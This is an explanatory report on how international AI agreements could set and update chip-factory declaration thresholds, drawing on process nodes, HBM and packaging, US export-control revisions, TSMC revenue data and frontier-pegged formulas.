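# Updating AI chip production thresholds in an international agreement as technology advances

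## What a chip production threshold does and why it goes out of date

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), a chip factory or its output is declarable only if it exceeds a technical threshold. The state where the factory is located must then report it to the other parties or to an international body. States would want these declarations because the most capable AI systems depend on specialized chips that few companies can make. A government can better judge what its rivals can do with AI if it knows how many of these chips they produce.

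Negotiators have to describe chip factories in the technical terms of the year they sign. Chipmakers bring in a new generation of technology every two or three years, and AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they already have. A threshold that made sense at signing can therefore become outdated even if nobody breaks the agreement.

### What goes into an AI chip

The H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia, has become the industry's standard point of comparison. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, it combines three inputs: an advanced logic die, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A factory (a "fab") makes logic dies by building up circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light, and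 then cutting the wafer into dies. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Packaging joins the two on a common base. The most important packaging method at present is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes almost all advanced logic.

Very few firms supply the memory, lithography machines and packaging used to make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, according to the paper, which also identifies no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale.

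A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. The reference site WikiChip defines it as a specific manufacturing process and its design rules. Engineers name nodes by a length, such as 7 nm or 5 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer node. The frontier node is the most advanced one in volume production anywhere on a given date.

The length in a chip process's name once corresponded to something on the chip, but it no longer does. When Intel changed its transistor design at the "22 nm" node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch (half the repeat distance of the pattern) was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide, according to *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A name can also change while the technology stays the same. *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial from the chip analysis firm TechInsights,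 points out that Samsung's 4LPX process has the same dimensions as its 5LPE process. So a treaty clause reading "5 nm or better" would rest on manufacturers' own labels. Companies have had good reason to choose small numbers that make their processes look advanced, but a duty to declare would give some of them a reason to choose larger ones.

Engineers have proposed replacing node names with two real distances, the spacing of the transistor gates and the spacing of the metal wires above them. *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* (Moore) describes another replacement, which gives three densities. For the leading technology of the time, these were 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 processor-to-memory connections per square millimetre. This would suit AI chips fairly well, because memory and its connections matter to them as much as logic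 does. But someone would have to measure the densities or trust the manufacturer's figures, whereas node names are easy to look up.

### Why count chips at the factory

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips from manufacture onwards works better than looking for finished chips in data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge chips, whereas a determined state could probably build a secret data centre, and AI chips look much like other computer hardware from a distance.

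Satellites can reliably detect only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts of power, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A site just under the detection limit therefore holds less than a thousandth of the total, and a state could have many such sites.

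*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the unit, one H100 chip's computing power, as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840, the chip's "total processing performance", a measure that US export controls also use. Epoch AI instead compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations. The two methods agree for a chip that, like the H100, doubles its speed at 8 bits. But a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and gains no speed at 8 counts as one H100 under the draft treaty and as half of one in Epoch AI's data. Two governments using different methods could therefore honestly report figures for the same factory's output that differ by a factor of two.

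Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for many. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Of the eight proposed agreements and verification schemes they compare, six would track chip production and three would inspect chip factories.

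Inspections and production limits depend on declarations, although a declaration by itself restricts nothing. Inspectors have no obvious grounds for visiting a factory that nobody had to declare.

### Over-capture and under-capture

Over-capture is ordinary production that a threshold makes declarable although it matters little for AI. Under-capture is AI-relevant production that the threshold leaves undeclared. To relax a threshold is to move it so that fewer factories are declarable; to tighten it is to move it so that more are. ("Raise" and "lower" would only confuse, since a more advanced node has a smaller number.)

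A threshold based only on advanced logic would cover many non-AI chips from the start. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The rest of the logic went mostly into products such as phones and ordinary computers, though some went into AI chips from smaller designers. A threshold based on HBM or CoWoS would apply almost entirely to AI chips.

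Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have small side effects. They grant that the same processes make both AI chips and smartphone chips, but argue that an inspector can easily tell the two apart because current AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. This seems right about chips but is less reassuring about factories. A state would still have to declare a plant that makes both kinds, and someone would have to check that the rest of its output really is phone chips. Those checks would take up inspectors' limited time and could involve production figures that manufacturers guard closely.

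Under-capture leaves a supply of AI chips that nobody counts, which the agreement was meant to prevent. It is also harder to notice than over-capture, because nobody complains about being left out, whereas companies covered by an overly wide threshold will complain loudly to their governments.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

An old threshold tends towards over-capture because ordinary products move onto the nodes it covers. While a node is new, its wafers are expensive and the buyers are mostly makers of premium phones and fast processors. As costs fall, cheaper phones start to use the node, followed by cars and household electronics. A threshold that negotiators set close to the frontier node can, several generations later, cover chips that carmakers rely on.

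As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold tends to capture too little. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. If the trend held, about 5 H100-equivalents could do the same work as 16 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and a little over half of one after three. The same applies to factories. In two years, a plant whose chips run at a ninth of an H100's speed would be as useful for reaching that fixed level of ability as a plant making the same number of H100s is today. Progress can also come in jumps. The same line of research attributes a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress, to the transformer alone, the network design behind current language models.

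Advances in chip design and packaging also make a threshold go out of date. CoWoS packaging can join several logic dies and memory stacks in one unit, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains. A designer who cannot get the newest node can put more dies from an older node into a package, though the electricity bill will be higher.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the parties fear a particular level of ability, whoever reaches it, then every older node becomes more dangerous each year. If they mainly care about who is ahead, it matters less, because a better algorithm helps the owner of new chips at least as much as the owner of old ones. Scher and colleagues are concerned with a fixed level, and their draft would restrict research on algorithms and chips partly to slow the increase in danger from older nodes. It is hard to say whether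 such restrictions would hold.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that controls on chip factories weaken as the computing power needed for a violation falls. But they judge that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, and they expect small hidden data centres to evade inspectors well before hidden factories do. Their argument does not cover factories below the production threshold, which can operate openly and still supply AI chips that the agreement does not count.

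The two opposite drifts do not cancel out, because both can affect the same plant. For example, a plant on an older node might mostly make car chips but could also make usable AI chips. Including it under the threshold over-captures the car chips, while leaving it out under-captures the AI capacity. Moving a single threshold can only replace one error with the other. A second criterion would help, such as whether the plant's dies are packaged with HBM.

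Some kinds of threshold are more prone to over-capture or under-capture than others. A fixed line at a named node is prone to both. So is a fixed line set by computing speed, because ordinary chips get faster while AI developers need less speed for the same result. A line based on HBM or CoWoS captures few ordinary products today, but it would capture more if phones or laptops adopted the same parts, and it would miss any AI chip designed to work without them. A threshold pegged a set distance behind the frontier node relaxes as the frontier advances. This limits over-capture but allows under-capture, because older nodes are becoming more useful for AI at the same time. A schedule that the parties fix in advance can err in either direction if their forecast is wrong. Periodic review could in principle correct for both problems, but the line stays fixed between reviews and when a review fails.

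### The situation in late 2026

No agreement obliges any state to declare its AI chip production. Draft texts exist, and the one by Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed. It sets the threshold for "advanced" chips at the 28 nm node and has a technical body propose changes to definitions, but it leaves the definition of an AI chip production facility to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

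The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but mostly about subjects other than chip production. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents. The US trade representative said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's commerce ministry called this round the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it produced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits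 and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November, but public reports do not make clear whether it took place. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. There Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions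 that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The United States currently seeks to withhold advanced chips from China, and the two countries would need a quite different agreement to count each other's chip factories. Evidence on how to keep a threshold current has to come from draft agreements and from older regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls.

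### What an update rule has to settle

Negotiators would have to base the threshold on a node name, a physical dimension, a chip's speed, the presence of HBM, or some combination. The choice affects how often the threshold will need updating and how much room there is to dispute which side of it a given factory falls on.

The agreement would also have to say who can change the threshold and how often it is reviewed. If changes require consensus, any participating state can block them. A vote or a technical body with its own powers removes that veto, so a state that fears being outvoted may refuse to sign. A formula can update the threshold without a decision, as long as everyone accepts the measurements that go into it. If computing needs fall threefold each year, they fall by a factor of 243 between five-yearly reviews. Annual reviews keep closer to the technology but reopen negotiations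 every year.

The agreement also needs a default rule in case the parties cannot agree at a review. The old threshold might stay, it might lapse, or a provisional change might stand until the parties replace it. A state that is content with the default has little reason to negotiate.

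## Fixed thresholds

The simplest approach is to have no update rule. Negotiators write a number into the agreement, and it stays there until the parties amend the text. There are good arguments for this approach, even though chipmaking changes quickly.

### The case for leaving the line alone

A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and can run for decades. Under a fixed threshold, the owner and every government know before construction starts whether the plant will be declarable. Nobody has to establish what the frontier node is, so nobody gains by announcing a new node early or late. Because the threshold needs no further decision, no state can hold up an update to extract a concession on another issue.

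A threshold set at a process node is also fairly easy to apply inside a factory, because a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) runs the process and knows which node it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, came to value this after relying on limits on chip speed. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that customers could misstate how fast their chips would be, and the foundry often had no way to tell. Customers could also order a die just under the limit and have another firm package it into a product that exceeded it. The advantage of a node threshold shrinks in an international agreement, where the foundry is the party under suspicion. A foreign inspector would have to measure what the foundry knows from its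 own paperwork.

The most persuasive argument for a fixed threshold is that a 7 nm plant does not get worse at making AI chips when a competitor opens a 2 nm plant. If the parties worry about anyone having a certain amount of computing power, progress at the frontier gives them no reason to stop counting the older plant. Better algorithms would even be a reason to tighten the threshold, because they let the same chips do more. The parties would have to make that change themselves, but a fixed threshold at least avoids loosening automatically.

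### Kilotons, kilograms and nanometres

Some fixed numbers in arms control have lasted well. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, about 4.2 trillion joules, so the limit did not become obsolete even though weapon designs changed a great deal. But test yields were hard to measure, because each side had to estimate the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the surrounding rock. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better methods.

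The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb. Physics limits how little material a bomb can use, but the amount needed also depends on the designers' skill. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a good modern design needs less. Technology has therefore reduced the amount needed even for nuclear weapons, but only by perhaps a factor of a few in eighty years. For AI training, Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a factor of three every year.

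A node name is a much weaker basis for a fixed threshold than a kiloton. It doesn't correspond to any measurement on the chip, and what a plant at a given node can contribute to AI depends on memory, packaging and algorithms that its owner may buy elsewhere. The closest equivalent to a kiloton would be a plant's yearly output in H100-equivalents. That unit would stay the same, but the danger posed by each H100-equivalent would keep growing. The threshold would also be circular, because the other parties would need to know a plant's output before they could tell whether its owner had to report it.

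### The 28 nm line in the draft treaty

The 28 nm threshold that defines "advanced" chips in Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft has a limited role. Parties may sell ordinary advanced chips to each other freely, and need authorization only to sell them, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. Monitoring of a factory depends instead on whether it is "producing or potentially producing AI chips".

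The draft treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, so the 28 nm floor applies to both. Accelerators from a 40 nm plant would not be AI chips under the treaty, however many a state produced. Which plants are covered depends even more on the word "potentially". A narrow reading would exclude a 28 nm plant with no AI customers, while a broad reading would include nearly every logic plant at 28 nm or better, since its owner could accept an order for AI chips next year. The treaty's unwritten annex would have to settle which reading applies.

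There is a reasonable case for setting the floor at 28 nm, even though the frontier is at 2 nm. Google's first AI accelerator, which the company began using in 2015, was a 28 nm chip that could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion, roughly 21 times as many. If computing needs fall threefold each year, that gap closes in a little under three years. This comparison overstates the old chip's usefulness, because it could run trained models but not train them, and its memory was very slow. However, a modern designer working at 28 nm could do better than Google did in 2015.

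Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, and their technical body could propose new definitions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change some limits at once for thirty days. This power applies to training limits, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not to the 28 nm definition. Either of the executive council's two founding members, the United States and China, could veto a change to that definition. In practice, the definition would therefore be close to fixed.

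### The American lines since 2022

The United States has more experience with fixed thresholds for chip factories than any other country. In October 2022 it replaced its rough practice of keeping China two generations behind with specific numbers. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips at 16/14 nm or better, DRAM (a computer's working memory) with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or NAND (the memory used for storage) with at least 128 layers. American suppliers and staff needed a licence to help such a factory in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) grouped these categories under one defined term, "advanced-node integrated circuits".

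The DRAM threshold failed first. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), memory makers could fit much more data into each square millimetre without reducing the half-pitch, by using more compact cells and stacking memory in layers. The threshold also did not cover HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM. In December 2024 the bureau therefore replaced half-pitch with two criteria, classing a DRAM chip as advanced if each memory cell covered less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

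The Bureau of Industry and Security revised those figures six weeks later, in January 2025. It had taken them from an industry roadmap, where they follow from the geometry of the memory cell. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long, so a half-pitch of 18 nm gives an area of 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. But the memory that manufacturers sold as equivalent to 18 nm had larger cells. The bureau changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres, which corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm on the same geometry, and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added a test for dies with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used in stacking. Officials said the new limits were what they had always meant by 18 nm, but the revision brought in factories that the December figures had left out. They also corrected a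 note that had measured memory density in gigabytes instead of gigabits, a difference of a factor of eight.

The bureau could fix these problems quickly because a government can change a threshold in its own law without any other government's consent. If a treaty had contained the December figures, every party would have had to accept the correction, including any state whose memory factories had just fallen outside the threshold. The American record therefore shows how soon a fixed threshold can go wrong, but offers little evidence of how well a treaty would cope.

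Officials left the logic threshold at 16/14 nm in both revisions. One reason it has held up better may be that it depends on transistor structure as well as the process name. It also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, in which the channel stands up from the surface as a fin or is surrounded by the gate. An analyst can identify these transistors under a microscope even if the manufacturer renames the process.

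The other reason is that the bureau let ordinary chips qualify for exemptions. Since January 2025 it has presumed that a foundry's chips at 16/14 nm or better are restricted AI chips, unless an approved designer vouches for them or the foundry or an approved packaging firm attests that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. A treaty could also combine a broad threshold with exemptions, but rival governments would probably find it harder to agree on an approved list than a single government would to draw one up.

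American law still used more than one threshold for chips in 2026. In the June 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the chip-subsidy rules treat logic chips as "legacy" if they come from the 28 nm generation or older. A planar 22 nm plant is therefore too advanced to count as legacy under the subsidy rules but not advanced enough to fall under the export rules. For memory, the subsidy rules keep the 18 nm half-pitch and 128-layer limits, even though export officials had abandoned the half-pitch limit as too easy to avoid. The commerce secretary can add further chip types by public notice.

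The United States relaxed its export controls on finished chips in January 2026. Under the new rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials consider exports case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 has a total processing performance of 15,840, which is below the first threshold. The rule covers which chips a company may sell, not which factories count as advanced, though one of its conditions is meant to stop exports from using up foundry capacity that the United States needs.

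### How much ordinary production a node line covers

Over-capture can be expressed as a share:

over-capture = ordinary wafers ÷ all declared wafers

If a threshold makes 100 wafers declarable and 12 of them carry AI chips, over-capture is 88%. Epoch AI's estimate of a 12% AI chip share in 2025 covers only the four largest designers, which implies that actual over-capture was slightly below 88%.

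TSMC's accounts show how much of the leading foundry's business different thresholds would cover. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that 2 nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm 33%, 5 nm 28% and 7 nm 10%. The table adds these shares up and compares them with TSMC's second-quarter results (TSMC, 2026) and with the late 2025 shares in The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

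| Threshold | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm or better | 23% | 33% | 41% |
| 5 nm or better | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 7 nm or better | 74% | 77% | 79% |

Older nodes, including 16 nm and 28 nm, made up the remaining 21% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the latest quarter, so a threshold at 16/14 nm or 28 nm would cover at least 79%. Coverage grew fastest for the threshold nearest the frontier. If negotiators had set a threshold at 3 nm in late 2025, the share of revenue it covered would have risen from 23% to 41% in a year.

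These are shares of revenue, and advanced wafers cost far more than old ones, so they must make up a smaller share of wafers than of revenue. Growth over time is easier to interpret, because S&P Global (2026) found that analysts expected TSMC's growth to come mainly from selling more wafers and running its factories closer to capacity, and less from higher prices. The figures also cover only TSMC. Many other firms make chips at 28 nm and 16/14 nm, and a threshold there would cover a great many plants that have never made an AI chip.

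The chips made on those nodes are often mundane. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes a 16 nm memory technology that had just qualified for use in cars, and a high-voltage 28 nm process in its second year of volume production. The 28 nm threshold would cover both, and the American 16/14 nm threshold would also cover the first.

TSMC's "high-performance computing" category also doesn't show how much of its output is for AI. The category accounted for 57% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but it includes chips for PCs and game consoles, according to 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results* (2025). Epoch AI's figure of 12% is lower partly because the category includes many other chips and partly because the two figures measure different things. An agreement that relied on company accounts to separate AI chips from the rest would badly mismeasure AI chip production.

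The over-capture share can improve even as a threshold covers more ordinary plants. It depends only on the ratio of AI wafers to ordinary ones, so it falls whenever AI production grows faster than ordinary production. Suppose a threshold covers 880,000 ordinary wafers and 120,000 AI wafers a month, and ordinary production then grows by 15% a year while AI production doubles each year. After three years, the threshold covers about 1,338,000 ordinary wafers and 960,000 AI wafers a month, and over-capture has fallen from 88% to 58%. But if an ordinary plant makes 40,000 wafers a month, the number of ordinary plants covered has risen from 22 to about 33.

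TSMC's older nodes are a real example of the same arithmetic. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, their share of wafer revenue fell from 26% to 21%, while TSMC's total revenue rose from $33.1 billion (TSMC, 2025) to $46.7 billion. If we apply these shares to total revenue, which slightly overstates wafer sales, revenue from older nodes grew by 14%, from about $8.6 billion to $9.8 billion.

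When over-capture is already high, the share also barely responds to a change in the threshold. Suppose 88 of every 100 covered wafers are ordinary, and the threshold moves to an older node, which adds 50 ordinary wafers and no AI chips. Over-capture rises from 88% to 92%. A negotiator might accept that increase, though it means declaring 57% more ordinary production. Parties assessing a threshold's burden should count the ordinary plants it covers as well as the share.

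### AI chips from older nodes

A threshold close to the frontier would avoid most of this over-capture, but it would miss a large part of AI chip production. Nvidia's Blackwell processors and AMD's MI300 series both belong to TSMC's 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. In late 2025, the most advanced node in TSMC's results was 3 nm, and the customers using it included Apple and MediaTek. A threshold of "3 nm or better" at that time would have made phone chips declarable but left out the processors companies were using to train the leading AI systems. AI chip designers have since been moving to 3 nm, but they have generally adopted new nodes after phone makers and may well continue to do so.

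China's chip production is less advanced. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two dies in one package, belongs to the 7 nm class and performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.8 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make around 600,000 of them in 2026, which would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 3% of the world's cumulative capacity at the start of 2026, and a shortage of HBM could easily have kept actual output lower. But the planned output would be enough for 30,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin.

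Scher and colleagues give Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a cluster that their treaty would cover. Its 384 chips are equivalent to about 310 H100s. Under a factory threshold of 5 nm, the cluster would be subject to monitoring, but the plant that made its chips would not have to declare them. Inspectors would have to find each such cluster after its chips had left the factory, even though counting chips at the factory is supposed to make that search unnecessary.

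The American threshold at 16/14 nm and the draft treaty's at 28 nm both avoid this gap because they were set well behind the nodes that AI designers use today. A wide margin is a fixed threshold's main protection against under-capture, but it also captures the ordinary plants within that margin.

### What a declaration costs

The burden on ordinary plants that cross the threshold depends on what their owners must do once the plants become declarable. If they only have to fill in a form, the burden is close to nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the reporting changes in its January 2025 rule to produce 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes each. At that rate, the owners of the 33 ordinary plants in the example above would spend a total of about 30 hours a year on quarterly reports. This excludes the time needed to gather the information, but even a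 hundred times as much work would be a trivial expense for companies of this size.

American officials have also used light reporting for factories below the threshold. Under an exception in the December 2024 Federal Register rule, a supplier may ship certain equipment to a listed factory that does not make advanced chips. The supplier must notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days, and confirm once a year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. If it learns otherwise, it has one business day to report it. Only one company qualified at first. A similar duty in a treaty would give the parties some information about plants just below the threshold, where under-capture is most likely to begin.

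Inspection burdens foundries far more, mostly because inspectors might see confidential information. A foundry's recipes and yields (the proportion of working chips it gets from each wafer) are among its most valuable secrets, and the chip designs belong to its customers. The bureau found that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file. An international inspector who wanted proof that a wafer carried phone chips could therefore need information that the foundry itself has no right to examine.

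Scher and colleagues point to less intrusive methods used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stayed at the gates of certain factories, weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-rayed them. They concede that chips are harder to inspect because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside. Chips are also easier to smuggle out than missiles because they fit in a briefcase.

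The definition of a single plant also matters. Under the December 2024 rule, American officials treat each building as a separate facility, but they presume that connected buildings all make advanced chips if production can pass between them. An old production line can so become subject to controls because its owner built a new one next door and joined the two buildings with a corridor. This would add an entry to a declaration form, but under an inspection regime it could open the whole site to foreign inspectors.

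Scher and colleagues' draft goes further than inspection. It requires AI chip production to stop at any facility where monitoring is not feasible, and it lets the executive council limit how many AI chips a party produces each year. A company would therefore fight hard to stay below the threshold, and its government would probably support it. The same 28 nm threshold that companies might tolerate for decades in a reporting agreement could be challenged within a few years in this one.

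Negotiators could avoid much of the conflict by attaching different duties to different thresholds. Every logic plant at 28 nm or below might file a yearly form, while inspectors would visit only the plants whose dies are packaged with HBM. The first threshold could then stay fixed for a long time, because a yearly form is such a small burden. The second would need more attention, because it would give designers a reason to build AI chips without HBM.

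## Thresholds pegged to the frontier node

An agreement can set its threshold at "two generations behind the frontier node" instead of a fixed node such as "5 nm". The threshold then relaxes automatically each time a chipmaker starts volume production at a newer node. American officials have long used standards of this kind to decide what can be sold to China, but nobody has yet used one to decide which factories a state must declare.

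### The rule as a formula

The rule needs a numbered list of generations: 1 for 16/14 nm, 2 for 10 nm, 3 for 7 nm, 4 for 5 nm, 5 for 3 nm and 6 for 2 nm. A factory of generation g is declarable on date t if

g ≥ F(t) − L

where F(t) is the number of the frontier generation on that date and L is the lag. With the frontier at 2 nm and a lag of two, F(t) − L is 6 − 2 = 4, so factories at 5 nm or better are declarable. The table applies the same lag to the dates on which TSMC began volume production of its last three generations.

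| Frontier node | Volume production at TSMC | Threshold with a lag of two | Node that drops off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | Second quarter of 2020 | 10 nm or better | 16/14 nm |
| 3 nm | December 2022 | 7 nm or better | 10 nm |
| 2 nm | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5 nm or better | 7 nm |

The frontier advanced by one generation about every two and three-quarter years. With a lag of L generations, a factory that opens at the frontier drops off the list after L + 1 further generations, or about eight years if L is two. TSMC's first 7 nm plant, which began volume production in April 2018, would have dropped off after seven and a half years.

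A lag of one generation would set today's threshold at 3 nm and leave out Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which belong to the 5 nm generation. A lag of three would keep 7 nm plants on the list until the generation after 2 nm, which TSMC plans for 2028. Each extra generation of lag therefore keeps a plant on the list about three years longer.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a new generation. TSMC's next process after 2 nm is A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer but otherwise resembles 2 nm. If A16 counted as a new generation, the threshold would move to 3 nm as soon as A16 entered volume production, and the plants that make Blackwell would no longer be on the list.

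### Where the frontier is

Dating a new generation from its first announcement would move the threshold too early, because companies announce nodes long before they can manufacture them. IBM, which has no volume chip factories, announced a 2 nm test chip in May 2021. With a lag of two generations, that announcement would have moved the threshold to 5 nm more than four years early. At the time, Nvidia's leading AI chip, the A100, was made in a 7 nm plant.

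Volume production is a better test, although companies use the term loosely. Samsung announced the start of 3 nm production in June 2022, six months before TSMC, but had few customers. An agreement could count a node as in volume production only once it reaches a minimum number of wafers a month. Someone would have to verify that number, because chipmakers rarely publish wafer counts by node.

The parties could instead define the frontier by a minimum market share, for example as the newest node that brings in at least 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue. The 5 nm node passed 10% in the fourth quarter of 2020 and 3 nm in the fourth quarter of 2023. The 2 nm node had reached only 8% by the third quarter of 2026, so the frontier would still be 3 nm, and 7 nm plants would still be declarable. Under the volume-production test, those plants stopped being declarable a year ago.

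The leading firm's decisions move the threshold under all three definitions. A company with older plants could get them off the list sooner by announcing a new node early or by shipping a small first batch. A trailing state's plants also come off the list when a foreign company advances, even if nothing in those plants has changed.

US officials faced the same problem when node names still roughly matched real dimensions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, notes that a Navy researcher put the commercial state of the art in 2001 at 0.18 microns (180 nm), while industry put it at 0.13. Each generation then shrank features by about 28%, so two generations behind 0.13 microns was about 0.25 (0.13 ÷ 0.72²), and two behind 0.18 was about 0.35. China's best plants could make 0.18-micron chips, so they were either level with the frontier or one generation behind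 it, depending on which estimate was right.

### Measuring the node

A peg can do without node names if it uses the spacing of the gates and of the finest metal wires. The chip industry's international roadmap of 2021 gives these as 51 and 30 nm for the 5 nm generation, 48 and 24 nm for 3 nm, and 45 and 20 nm for 2 nm. Multiplying each pair gives areas of 1,530, 1,152 and 900 square nanometres. The rule could then be that a factory is declarable if

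gate pitch × metal pitch ≤ 2 × the same product at the frontier

With the frontier at 2 nm, the limit is 1,800 square nanometres. That includes the 5 nm generation and excludes TSMC's 7 nm process, whose pitches of about 57 and 40 nm multiply to 2,280. When the frontier was at 3 nm, the limit would have been 2,304. TSMC's 7 nm process would have been 1% below that, so its plants would have been declarable. Plants using a 7 nm process with wires one nanometre further apart would not have been (57 × 41 = 2,337). The agreement would need to specify how to measure the pitches and what error to allow.

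Transistor density has a similar problem. Published estimates put TSMC's 2 nm process at about 313 million transistors per square millimetre and Samsung's at about 231 million. A threshold set at half the frontier density would be about 157 million using TSMC's figure. Estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process range from about 138 to 171 million, so the threshold could include or exclude that whole generation, depending on which estimate the parties accepted.

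Someone also has to certify the result. The frontier is fairly easy to check, because the newest chips go into phones that anyone can buy and put under a microscope. But this check has to wait until the phones are on sale, and Apple's first phone with a 3 nm chip from TSMC went on sale nine months after volume production began. A trailing state's factory is harder to check, since its AI chips may go only to domestic customers. And if certification needs every party's approval, any party can block it, which the formula was meant to prevent.

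### The case for a peg

A working peg, like a fixed threshold, needs no vote. Companies can estimate years ahead when a plant will drop off the list. The list also stays shorter than under a fixed threshold, because an old generation drops off whenever a new one is added.

Most ordinary chips come from nodes far behind the frontier. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) cites an industry estimate that in 2006 about 82% of China's chipmaking capacity was four to seven generations old, and only about 7% of the chips it made were within one generation of the state of the art. A threshold pegged just behind the frontier would have exempted nearly all of that production.

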